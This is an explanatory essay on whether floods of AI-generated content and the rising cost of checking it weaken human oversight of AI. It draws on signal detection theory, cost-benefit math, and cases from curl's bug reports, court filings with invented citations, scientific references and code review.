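# AI-generated content, the cost of checking it, and human oversight of AI

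## What is the worry, and which steps does it depend on?

Synthetic content is text, images, audio, video or code that comes wholly or mostly from an AI system. Much of it is trivial, such as a padded email, a summary above the search results or an illustration in a feed. Some of it matters a great deal, such as an AI reading of a brain scan or an AI-written change to a bank's payment software. For outputs like these, hospitals, companies and lawmakers rely on human oversight, meaning arrangements in which a person can inspect, approve, correct or stop what an AI system does. Checking content is slower than generating it. Verification cost is the time, effort and skill it takes to find out whether a claim or a piece of work is right. People have to fit checking both trivial and serious material into the same working day, so the worry is that a large amount of trivial material leaves them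 worse at catching the errors that matter.

On an ordinary weekday, a radiologist might look at her phone over breakfast and see two pictures of a flood that may never have happened and a search summary about a school closure. At work she skims a few dozen messages, many of which sound like a chatbot wrote them, then the AI-written minutes of a meeting she attended and a colleague's slides with one odd-looking citation. She checks almost none of it because little depends on it. Late in the afternoon, an AI tool marks a head scan as free of bleeding. If the tool is wrong and she agrees with it, the patient may die.

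She is fictional, but the volume is realistic. According to Microsoft, the average worker receives 117 emails a day, most of them skimmed in under a minute, and 153 chat messages. Microsoft does not count AI-written messages separately. In 404 Media's *Your AI Use Is Breaking My Brain*, a reporter describes listening to a podcast about taxes and suspecting that AI had written the script. The reporter lost track of what was being said while wondering about this, and turned the podcast off.

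The framing is older than AI. In a 1971 essay, excerpted at length by the blog Conversable Economist (2015), the economist Herbert Simon observed that information consumes its recipients' attention, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He added that most of the burden falls on recipients rather than senders, and that a new information system lightens an organization's load only if it takes in more information than it puts out. An assistant that expands three bullet points into five paragraphs fails that test. Simon's argument treats attention as a budget, so it implies that time spent on junk is lost to other work. The worry about oversight usually includes a further claim that his argument does not imply: that junk will make a radiologist read scans worse even if she still has her full hour for them.

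### The chain

The argument has four steps. First, the amount of synthetic content grows. Second, people either put effort into judging it or give up on judging it. Third, that effort, or the habits they learn, affects how they do other tasks. Fourth, high-stakes oversight is one of those tasks, and it gets worse.

Nobody seriously disputes the growth, and there is survey evidence for the next step too. In September 2025, the coaching company BetterUp and the Stanford Social Media Lab asked 1,004 US desk workers about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but is unhelpful or wrong. Forty percent believed they had received some in the past month. Among managers the figure was 54%, which matters because managers often approve work. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because recipients were guessing what a machine wrote and BetterUp has services to sell. As Choudhuri, Meijer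 and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, the mechanism is an old one in workplace software, where a tool can save one person effort by shifting work to a colleague who gains nothing from it.

The weakest step is the carry-over to other tasks, which writers concerned with society as a whole tend to assume. *The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) argues that cheap, convincing fakes impose an "epistemic tax", meaning extra friction and expense in establishing what happened and who said what, and that repeated exposure can produce a "reality fatigue" in which people disengage. One of its main cases is a fraud in Hong Kong, where an employee authorized large transfers after a video meeting with colleagues whom the criminals had fabricated. That fraud took one good fake, aimed at one person with authority over money, and did not depend on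 a flood of generated content.

### What oversight asks of a person

Whether the damage reaches oversight also depends on what overseers do. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when its behavior creates a risk. Monitoring works only if the overseer has the relevant information, notices the cues in it and interprets them correctly. To intervene successfully, she also needs the authority and skill to act, and a workable action must exist in time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarizes the overseer's duties under the EU's AI Act: watching for anomalies, guarding against over-reliance, interpreting outputs, and overriding or disregarding them where necessary.

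That is a lot to ask of a human overseer, and appointing one does not guarantee any of it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that simply adding a human is unlikely to stop a system from producing wrongful outcomes. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the evidence as mixed: operators sometimes catch a machine's errors, sometimes accept them, and sometimes overrule correct outputs.

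A day of AI-generated junk could plausibly affect only part of a radiologist's oversight of AI. It might make her miss cues or bias how she interprets them, but it will not hide the scan from her or remove her authority to change a report. If the hospital's software shows her too little, or her manager punishes delays, oversight will fail even if she receives no junk.

### Load from outside the job and load within it

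Ambient content is material that people come across in feeds, search results, email and work documents without having asked to review it. The radiologist also has a separate workload from the oversight job itself, which depends on how many scans the hospital queues for her, how many of them the AI tool flags, and how long each takes. Either could hurt her performance, but they are different causes, and much of the evidence people cite for harm from ambient content is about the oversight workload.

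Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their evidence comes from people who use automated systems heavily, or who supervise AI agents and must keep approving their actions. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that when supervisory load exceeds capacity, reviewers keep approving at the usual rate but with little or no examination, so the institution seems from outside to be functioning. In *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), an analysis of 978 posts by software developers, a dominant complaint is that AI generates code faster than colleagues can review it. These are all problems for oversight, but none of this work shows that a reviewer with a manageable queue does worse because her news feed is full of low-quality content.

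The inference sometimes also runs from formal overseers to ordinary users. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats anyone who deals with AI output as in effect their own "human-in-the-loop", and concludes that they will suffer the same failures as formal overseers. They may, but nobody assigned the person scrolling through a feed to check it, trained them for the task or gave them a standard to apply, and Gaube and colleagues insist that oversight "does not arise incidentally". Findings about either group may therefore not apply to the other.

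Some cases fall on both sides of this distinction. A programmer who asks an AI agent for code is both its user and its overseer. A colleague's AI-drafted report arrives unrequested, like ambient content, but checking it becomes oversight work once the recipient has to sign it. Researchers can still use the distinction to decide what to vary. An experiment on the worry itself would keep the review queue the same and vary what people encountered before they started on it.

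### Four routes

If ambient content harms the radiologist's work, it could do so through fatigue, lost time, habit or general distrust, and each would produce different evidence.

*Fatigue.* Judging small things all day tires her, and she reads the late scan with less care. If this is right, the effect should pass with rest, and the slop she judged on Friday should not affect the scans she reads first thing after a good weekend. One recent survey is hard to square with the simplest version of this explanation. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, reports for the polling company Gallup that most people who frequently use AI at work notice no change in mental effort. However, these people were describing their own use of AI, not the work of checking what others produce with it, and tired workers don't always recognize how tired they are.

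*Lost time.* Sorting junk leaves the radiologist less time for scans. If that is the whole problem, the harm should disappear when the hospital protects her reviewing hours, because on this account nothing about the radiologist herself has changed. Protecting those hours would therefore also test the explanation. The average loss looks modest. Choudhuri and colleagues cite a survey in which US desk workers who had received workslop estimated that they spent 3.4 hours a month dealing with it, roughly 2% of a full-time job. But an average can hide larger losses on particular days, and losing 20 minutes matters more in the half hour before a deadline.

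*Habit.* Hundreds of times a week she skims AI output and moves on, and nothing happens, so skimming becomes her habit. Neither a holiday nor a protected calendar would break it, so the effect should persist after rest, which makes habit the most troubling of the four for anyone who runs an oversight scheme. Habit also depends the most on the carry-over step, because people have different habits in different settings. Many people skim email but read contracts line by line. For the worry to hold, the habit she forms in her inbox has to carry over to the reading room.

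*General distrust.* After seeing enough fakes, she doubts everything, including accurate output. She would then report more of the real errors, but also more errors that don't exist. When the 404 Media reporter asked friends for examples of AI spam from their feeds, several sent pictures that people had made. In the extreme form, which Ferrara calls cynicism, people believe nothing, not even true evidence. Distrust can also come from the rules of the job. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that because reviewers cannot reliably verify who used AI, they must treat any submission as possibly machine-made, so even purely human work takes more work to review.

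The predictions suggest ruling out tiredness first, by letting the radiologist rest, and then lack of time, by protecting her hours. If she still performs worse than a similar colleague who saw less junk, the cause is more likely to be habit or distrust, and her false alarms should help to show which.

### Hits, false alarms and two ways to get worse

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people decide under uncertainty, makes the point about false alarms exact. Imagine that each AI reading gives the radiologist some amount of evidence that it is wrong. Wrong readings give more on average than correct ones, but the two bell curves overlap. The distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, is her sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"). She reports an error whenever the evidence passes a threshold, her criterion, written c. At c = 0 the threshold lies midway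 between the peaks, and a positive c means that she demands more evidence before speaking up. A report of a real error is a hit. A report of an error in a correct reading is a false alarm. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution, and curves of equal width:

hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Now give her 1,000 AI readings, 50 of them wrong. The values of d′ and c below are illustrative, not measurements of real radiologists.

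| Reviewer | d′ | c | Hits | False alarms | Errors missed, of 50 | Correct readings reported, of 950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% | 8 | 151 |
| Stricter criterion | 2 | 0.5 | 69% | 7% | 15 | 63 |
| Lower sensitivity | 1.5 | 0 | 77% | 23% | 11 | 215 |
| General distrust | 2 | −0.5 | 93% | 31% | 3 | 293 |

A hospital that counted only missed errors could not distinguish a stricter reviewer from a less sensitive one, since both miss more. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) explains that counting false alarms would separate the two cases, because false alarms rise when sensitivity falls and drop when the criterion tightens. The hospital would also rate the distrustful reviewer as its best, because its count would leave out her 293 mistaken reports. Even identical results can mislead. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes two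 hypothetical forensic analysts who reach the same outcomes with different AI tools, although the design of each tool has led its user to demand a different amount of evidence.

The remedy depends on whether the reviewer's criterion or her sensitivity has changed. A reviewer with a stricter criterion can still tell good readings from bad as well as before, so more training in reading scans would help little. She needs different instructions, or an employer that stops blaming her for false alarms. A reviewer who has lost sensitivity may need sleep, more time per scan or better evidence on the screen to restore it. Telling her to be more suspicious is a poor substitute, because with d′ at 1.5 she can catch 84% of errors again only by moving her criterion to −0.25, which raises her false-alarm rate to 31%, nearly double what it was originally.

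*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) recommends this kind of analysis for oversight generally. It also extends the analysis to unfair outputs, provided that somebody first chooses a standard of fairness. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Straits Institute for Applied AI, 2026) uses the same formulas to score how well people check AI-assisted work. The institute is developing a commercial test of AI skills.

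The four routes do not each correspond to one of the two numbers. Fatigue and lost time should mostly lower d′, and distrust should lower c. Habit may affect both. Someone who skims by default may report only glaring errors, which is a stricter criterion, but she also gathers less evidence, which lowers her sensitivity. Lapses, when she does not attend to the item at all, can also change both numbers. If the radiologist from the table's first row passes 18% of readings without looking, her hits fall to 69% and her false alarms to 13%. The formulas then give a d′ of about 1.6 and a c of about 0.3, although her judgment of the scans she did look at is unchanged.

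The measurement is even harder when errors are rare. Skinner and Giesbrecht point out that studies of the vigilance decrement, the fall in detections as a person keeps watching for rare events, often record almost no false alarms from the start. The false alarm rate then can't fall noticeably when people adopt a stricter criterion, so the stricter criterion looks like lost sensitivity.

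## What does checking cost, and what happens when reviewers are flooded?

Of the four routes, lost time takes the least psychology to explain. Reviewers have limited hours, so when AI systems give them more to check, each item gets fewer minutes. This has already happened to several groups of reviewers, some of whom kept records. How much the flood hurt them depended a good deal on how much time and effort each check took and who had to spend it.

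### Why checking did not get cheaper too

In an essay on workslop, the economists Fahn and Li point out that length, polish and coherence were once imperfect signs of effort, so a busy manager could set aside a muddled memo without checking its claims. Now that a chatbot can make any memo fluent, she learns very little from how it reads and has to check its claims. Fahn and Li call this an "evaluation tax", because attention has to move from producing work to verifying it.

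Some work is still easy to check because a procedure can do it without anyone having to understand the whole. A programmer can run a test, and a lawyer can look up a case in a legal database. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer confirm every step, so even a very long proof takes little human effort to verify. But these procedures are narrow in scope. A test covers only the situations its author thought of, and a database search can show that a case exists but not that it supports the argument.

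Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that the quotations in his court filing did not exist. His correction removed the quotation marks but still misdescribed the cases. The cases were real, so confirming that they existed would not have revealed the errors. Somebody had to read the decisions and compare them with the filing. The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees in using AI.

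### When is a check worth making?

A check pays for itself when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance of an error, d is the chance that the check finds it, L is the loss if nobody does, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose that 5% of AI-written documents contain a serious error, that a check catches 80% of these errors, and that it takes $10 worth of someone's time. If an error would cost $200, the check saves 0.05 × 0.8 × $200 = $8 on average, so it isn't worth making. If an error would cost $100,000, the check saves $4,000. The break-even loss is $250.

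So the radiologist who ignores a doubtful search summary at breakfast and studies a head scan in the afternoon is behaving sensibly both times. Skipping low-stakes checks gives her no reason to skip high-stakes ones. Junk can damage her oversight work only if something, such as habit, stops her from applying the rule, or if the junk raises c, which it can do by taking up her time. Once her day is full, the cost of a check is the value of whatever else she would have done with those minutes, and that may be another check worth far more than $10.

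The rule also leads readers to check less as AI improves. If the error rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, the break-even loss rises from $250 to $2,500, and a sensible reader stops checking many things she used to check. If people also produce ten times as many documents, the number of errors stays the same, but fewer readers are looking for them.

Skipping a check can make sense for each reader and still be bad for readers as a group. Suppose an AI-written notice goes to 10,000 people, each of whom would lose $200 if it were wrong. With the numbers above, no reader should check it, and the expected loss across all of them is 0.05 × $200 × 10,000 = $100,000. Having every reader check would make things worse, because the checks would cost $100,000 and prevent only $80,000 of the loss. One check by the sender would prevent the same $80,000 for $10, but the sender has little reason to make it because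 the loss falls on other people. Economists call this an externality, and it is the main reason the total cost of AI-made junk can be large even when no recipient is careless.

### Workslop

The workslop survey is an attempt to measure this burden inside companies. BetterUp reports that recipients spent an average of 1 hour and 51 minutes on each piece, about 20 minutes longer than if the senders had done the work themselves. Respondents guessed that 15.4% of the work they received was workslop, and 53% admitted that at least some of what they sent might be. According to Fortune (2025), just under half of it passed between colleagues at the same level, while 18% of respondents had received it from people who reported to them.

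BetterUp computed a cost of $186 a month per person from the hours and the respondents' salaries. The widely repeated figure of $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people comes from multiplying $186 a month by 40% of the staff, which gives $8.9 million a year. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* confirms that the calculation uses the 40%.

The survey is a weak basis for a dollar figure, even apart from BetterUp's interest in selling a remedy. Nobody timed the work, so the hours come from respondents' memories. There is also no baseline from before chatbots, when people already lost hours to colleagues' bad drafts, so $186 is an estimate of the whole cost of poor AI-assisted work and is little help in working out how much AI has added. The sample size is unclear too, since BetterUp's page gives 1,004 respondents in the text and 1,150 in a footnote.

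### curl: the junk went away and the load grew

The best record of reviewers being flooded comes from curl, a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, its founder and lead developer, estimates that it has perhaps thirty billion installations. For years curl ran a bug bounty, which paid outsiders for reporting security flaws. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes a team of seven experienced maintainers who received three or four reports a week. Assessing a report took from hours to several days and usually involved more than one maintainer. Most reports did not describe a security problem.

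Chatbots made it easy to write such a report without finding anything. Stenberg analyzes one in his slides for an October 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. The supposedly faulty function did not exist, the crash did not happen and the reporter's debugging session was made up. The technology site LWN recounts how he tried to stem these reports. He made reporters declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. The project finally ended the bounty at the start of 2026.

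Then the reports got better. By April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and the share that described real vulnerabilities was back to 15–16%, at or above its level before AI. Better AI tools were probably a large part of the cause, since maintainers of Firefox, the Linux kernel, Python and many other projects told him that they had seen the same change. The end of the bounty, which removed the reward for sending in rubbish, may also have contributed. In October he wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that fabricated reports had been "practically gone" since spring, although every report of the previous few months had involved AI.

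None of this relieved the maintainers. In May, according to *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026), reports arrived at four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg's weekly email of May 18 mentions 18 in a single day, as many as the project had once received in two months. His email of October 24 mentions about ten a day for several days that month. A good report also takes longer to handle than a bad one. The maintainers can close a fabricated report once they see that the function it describes does not exist. If the flaw is real, they have to judge how serious it is, write a patch, work out when the fault entered the code and publish an advisory.

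The break-even rule explains why maintainers cannot ignore the reports. For a maintainer, p is the chance that a report describes a real flaw, and L is the harm to users if she ignores it. Better AI raised p, so it raised the expected harm from ignoring reports. The curl project brought its October release forward by a few weeks because of one report about what Stenberg called a "rather significant flaw" (*Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, 2026). The same release fixed 21 lesser vulnerabilities. A team that had decided to ignore AI-assisted reports would probably have missed most of them.

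Better reports are still far from perfect. In November Anthropic's scanning service, which curl had asked to join, sent the project 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email, about three months' worth at the pace of September 2025. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that five were real vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was so wrong that following its advice would have created the weakness it warned of. Thirteen days after the email, eleven of the bugs were still waiting for a fix. AI had made one part of the check quicker, since most such reports now come with code that triggers the problem. Deciding whether the problem could hurt anyone was still slow, and the reports were much too long.

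The overload has also led the curl team to deliberately change how it judges reports. Stenberg writes that the team now requires more before it calls something a low-severity vulnerability, which in signal detection terms is a stricter criterion. He argues that many of these flaws arise only from combinations of options that nobody uses. If so, the stricter criterion does not harm users. The team has also begun to handle minor reports in public and to cap each contributor's open code changes. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg describes the key maintainers as overloaded and expects no let-up for months.

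### Courts: fewer invented cases

Lawyers and people representing themselves have been filing documents that cite cases a chatbot invented. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, collects the decisions in which courts noticed the fake citations. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reported that he had collected 712 decisions, about 90% of them from 2025. By late November 2026 the total had reached 2,334, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

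The number of cases has been falling recently. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. The last figure covers a bit more than half the quarter, so at the same pace the full quarter would have about 200. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools. He also thinks publicity made the problem seem larger than it was, given how many cases courts handle.

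Britain does not show the same decline. The barrister Matthew Lee's tracker listed 76 suspected and confirmed cases on September 3 (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, 2026) and 100 by October 28 (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). These numbers are small, and the count can also rise when Lee finds older cases.

These counts include only the errors that somebody noticed. Law360 Canada makes this point about 111 Canadian decisions that mention fictitious cases. In 54 of them, the court did not identify the citations, and no researcher can count the fictitious cases that nobody noticed. The decline could also partly reflect a change in the kind of error. A better model cites real cases, and if it misdescribes them, the mistake resembles the one in Brinsa's story and takes much longer to find.

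Looking up a case is one of the easiest checks to do, but some of the people who skipped it may not have known how, or that they needed to. In 78% of the Canadian decisions, the invented cases came from people without a lawyer. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society examined 114 cases involving lawyers and found that about 90% of the firms were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. Lawyers at small firms may have fewer colleagues to read a draft, but small firms are also common, so the percentage alone does not show that their lawyers are more careless.

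Opposing lawyers and judges had to check citations that the filers hadn't checked, and courts have started to make filers pay some of the cost. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* describes one ruling for more than $66,000 against a litigant who had no lawyer. It also quotes Charlotin's caution that invented citations are often only one of several reasons for such sanctions. There is no good evidence either way on whether judges who spent time looking up fake cases decided their other cases worse.

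### Science: more papers, more invented references

In research, looking up one reference is quick, but the number of references makes checking them all a huge job. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large collections, including the preprint server arXiv. It conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone, and found that preprint moderation and journals' own procedures caught only a fraction of them. A person spending one minute on each of the 111 million references would need about a thousand working years. The audit shows that software can do much of this work, so publishers could use software for it too. Software cannot yet determine as easily whether a real paper supports the sentence that cites it.

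The figure is for 2025, before most of the improvement in court filings that Charlotin describes, and the number for 2026 may well be lower. The volume of papers is a separate problem. In October 2025 arXiv stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review, saying that AI had made such papers quick and easy to write. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, received 21,575 submissions in 2025, up from 15,671 a year earlier. AI can't explain all of that growth, because the field was already expanding fast. The organizers had to find reviewers for nearly 6,000 more papers, largely from among the researchers writing them.

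Scientists can also create a backlog for themselves if they use AI to think of hypotheses faster than they can run experiments to test them. This backlog is less dangerous than a backlog of security flaws, though, because an untested hypothesis mostly does no harm.

### Deloitte: an unchecked report without a flood

Fahn and Li's main example is a 237-page report that Deloitte Australia wrote for the Australian government. The report contained apparent AI errors, including citations of nonexistent papers and a misattributed legal quotation. In October 2025, Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee.

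This failure differs in kind from the others it is often cited with, because Deloitte's staff were not flooded with other people's reports. Suppose the report had 150 references and each took two minutes to look up. One junior employee could have checked them all in five hours, at a tiny fraction of the cost of a public refund. By the break-even rule, the check was well worth making.

Fahn and Li attribute this to firms rewarding what they can see. A manager sees a finished report but not the error that somebody prevented by reading the sources, so employees put their effort into finishing reports. If they are right, giving the staff more time would not have helped much unless somebody was also responsible for using it to check the references. The publicity does not seem to have solved the industry's problem. In June 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, 2026) described invented material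 in a report by another large consulting firm.

### Twice the code, no more reversals

The best evidence against alarm comes from a software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to complete twice as many code changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 changes at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per developer doubled, and the company's total output roughly tripled. The number of people reviewing code grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

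| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total code changes (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 310 |
| Share that any human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer commented | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 changes the company used to make, it later made 310. The number that went through without human review rose roughly ninefold, from about 11 to about 99. Human reviewers also commented on more changes than before, about 65 instead of 39, but these made up a smaller share of the total.

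If lighter review had let through a lot of bad code, we would expect developers to undo more of it, but the share of changes that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier one) fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers also did not open bug fixes more often than new features. These results count against the assumption that less human attention must mean worse work. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught what humans no longer looked for, or many of the old human reviews had never caught much.

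Reverts are a good measure of faults that show up quickly and annoy somebody, but not of the faults that oversight of important systems is meant to catch. Someone has to notice a fault before anyone can undo the change, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years. Code that works but that nobody understands doesn't get reverted either. Rare disasters are also hard to see in the share of changes reverted. If one change in 50,000 causes a major failure, the company should have seen about four among the 196,212, and even if weaker review had doubled that number to eight, the share of reverts would barely have moved. As He and colleagues acknowledge, their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability. They found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out that quality suffered.

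Although the share stayed flat, the total grew. Reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times while all changes rose about 1.8 times, and someone had to find and undo each extra mistake. These figures come from one company that was keen on AI and set no limit on what its developers could spend on the tools.

Other data suggest that the decline in review is widespread. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that people closed most changes made with AI without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organizations that develop AI, found that changes with traceable AI involvement were typically about 8 percentage points less likely to get a human review. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code as they had for code in general in early 2024. For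 code with no trace of AI, the figure was 46%.

That last number bears directly on the worry about carry-over. Reviewers still approved or rejected about 80% of the changes without traceable AI, but they left fewer than half as many comments per line as before. One explanation is that they spent time on AI-written code that they would otherwise have spent on other code. But some of the changes without traceable AI surely included AI-written code that left no trace, and automated reviewers may have made some human comments unnecessary.

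### Whose time gets lost

Stenberg described the displacement more plainly. In his weekly email of June 5, 2026, he says he apologized to curl's contributors for merging so few of their pending changes before a release, because the security reports had "effectively prevented" him from reviewing them. The reports had already taken up his evenings. In *The pressure*, he writes that he was working more than ever before and that his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time. A conscientious reviewer can hide a shortage of time for a while by working longer, which is one reason a steady error rate should not reassure her manager much.

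Lost time does weaken checking, and the best evidence for this comes from reviewers whose own queues grew. It is a much weaker explanation of how ambient content affects oversight. Suppose the radiologist spends 60 hours a month checking AI readings and loses the 3.4 hours a month that recipients of workslop reported. Even if all of that time came out of her checking, each reading would get about 6% less of her time. If the hospital instead doubled her queue, as the software company did to its reviewers, each reading would get 50% less.

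## What does constant exposure to AI-made content do to people's judgment?

Even if junk takes up little of the radiologist's time, it could change how she judges what she reads. She might come to doubt everything, or her judgment might get worse after she has had to assess too much. The likelihood of either depends partly on how much synthetic content she sees, which is harder to establish than headlines suggest.

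### Half the web, or a tenth of it

The two best-known estimates come from search marketing companies. Graphite's *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, from October 2025, is the source of the claim that AI writes 52% of new articles. Graphite ran about 43,000 English-language articles and listicles from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, through a commercial AI detector. It counted an article as AI-generated if the detector attributed more than half of it to AI. The detector flagged 4.2% of the articles from before ChatGPT's release, which people almost certainly wrote. Correcting for the detector's measured error rates lowers the estimate to about 50%. Graphite's update, *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, averages three detectors and gives 49.9% for the first quarter of 2026, with little change over the previous year.

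Ahrefs, which sells search marketing software, got a higher number by counting more kinds of page. *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)* (Law, 2025) reports that 74.2% of pages created in April 2025 contained some AI text. Ahrefs used its own detector, which it was about to release to customers. According to a post by Gandon (2026) on a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list, Ahrefs classified 2.5% of the pages as purely AI-made, 25.8% as purely human and 71.7% as a mixture. The 74% therefore includes pages on which a person wrote most of the text and a chatbot edited a paragraph.

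Both companies benefit from publishing a striking number, but researchers who don't sell marketing services have also found a lot of AI text. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled new websites from the Internet Archive. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Pew Research Center, 2026) and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used old and new pages from Common Crawl.

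| Source | Pages | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite, early 2026 | New English articles | Mostly AI text | 50% |
| Law, April 2025 | New pages | Any AI text | 74% |
| Dolezal and colleagues, mid-2025 | New English websites | AI-generated or AI-assisted | 35% |
| Pew Research Center, July 2026 | All English pages | Significant signs of AI | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 | All pages, any language | AI-generated or AI-edited | 24% |

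Much of the spread comes from mixing old pages with new ones, since a large part of the web is older than ChatGPT. When Pew Research Center looked only at pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35% instead of 10%. Pew explains in its methodology that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and that these may not be typical.

Some of the disagreement is harder to explain. For pages entirely in English, Visokay and colleagues estimate 33%, more than three times Pew's figure from a month earlier, although both teams used the same open detector. Visokay's team excluded pages with very little text, used settings that flagged more pages, and corrected statistically for false flags and missed pages. Two careful teams can differ this much, so no single percentage deserves much confidence.

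The direction is clearer. Visokay and colleagues find that the share of all pages with AI text grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since. This is compatible with Graphite's plateau, because if AI keeps generating half of new articles, its share of all pages will rise as new pages accumulate. But the plateau doesn't explain why the growth sped up. Some forecasts were far too high. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) cites a 2022 Europol report that forecast AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026.

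### What people actually see

People don't read web pages at random, so the share of AI text they see may differ from its share of the web. Graphite found that AI-generated articles mostly do not appear in Google or ChatGPT. It suspects that they get less traffic than human-written ones, but it did not measure traffic. Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by centrality, meaning how many other well-connected sites link to them. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages on the most central sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% of pages on the least central, such as those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. The figure for US government and university sites was about 6%.

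EMARKETER, a market research firm, reports that Ahrefs found some AI text on 86.5% of top-ranking pages in search results, but classified only 4.6% as fully AI-generated. Someone who searches the web may therefore see many pages that AI helped write, but few that it wrote entirely.

These counts also leave out most of the radiologist's day, because a web archive does not contain her email, her colleagues' slides or the minutes of her meetings. Even when Pew Research Center (2025) tracked volunteers' browsing, it could not see apps, personalized feeds or pages behind a login, and it may have missed work devices. We therefore do not know how much ambient content an overseer sees before a shift or what share of it she notices.

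### Why people believe by default

Communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory holds that people normally believe what others tell them without considering that it might be false. They become suspicious only when something prompts them to, such as an obvious motive to lie, a contradiction with something they know, or a warning from a third party. They then look at the evidence and conclude that someone is deceiving them only if it is strong enough.

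Believing messages without checking them is usually sensible. *Automated Trust* (Levine, 2026), which applies the theory to AI and fact-checking, starts from the premise that most information is accurate enough. If two of the 100 messages a person receives in a day are false, and each message takes two minutes to check, checking them all would take three hours and 20 minutes and find at most two falsehoods. By the break-even rule, that is worth doing only if a false message could do a lot of damage.

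People seem to ration their checks roughly this way. Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed users of generative AI for *Trust it or not* and found four things that led them to verify its output: a violated expectation, the nature of the task, a personal stake in the answer, and the attitudes they already held. A violated expectation is a trigger in Levine's sense, and a personal stake makes being wrong matter more to the user.

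AI-made content can weaken this arrangement in two ways. A fluent fake may raise no suspicion, and genuine material may raise it because of an odd phrase or a strange shadow. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and found that people's accuracy in telling AI-made from human-made content generally clustered around chance. Voices were somewhat easier to judge than images, and images easier than text. In one experiment with just 21 participants, those who knew in advance that their conversation partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, against 52% for those who didn't know. So a warning about specific content may help, but a warning that applies to everything gives no hint about where to look.

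### Who pays for the doubt?

Cuihua Shen, who studies online misinformation at the University of California, Davis, thinks asking everyone to be skeptical is the wrong response. In an August 2026 article from UC Davis, she says that "seeing is believing" was useful because it saved people mental effort. If people have to question every picture, the burden moves from the platforms that carry the fakes to each viewer. Shen compares this to pollution. A few people can spoil a reservoir for everyone, and teaching each household to test its water does not clean the reservoir.

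As with the AI-written notice sent to 10,000 people, one check at the source would take far less work than leaving each person to check, but the platform has little reason to make it and may even earn money from the attention a fake attracts. Shen teaches media literacy herself, but she warns that focusing on training victims can hide the causes of the problem. As an alternative, she points to Singapore, where the law penalizes people and platforms that share falsehoods, but critics say ministers can use that law to silence opponents.

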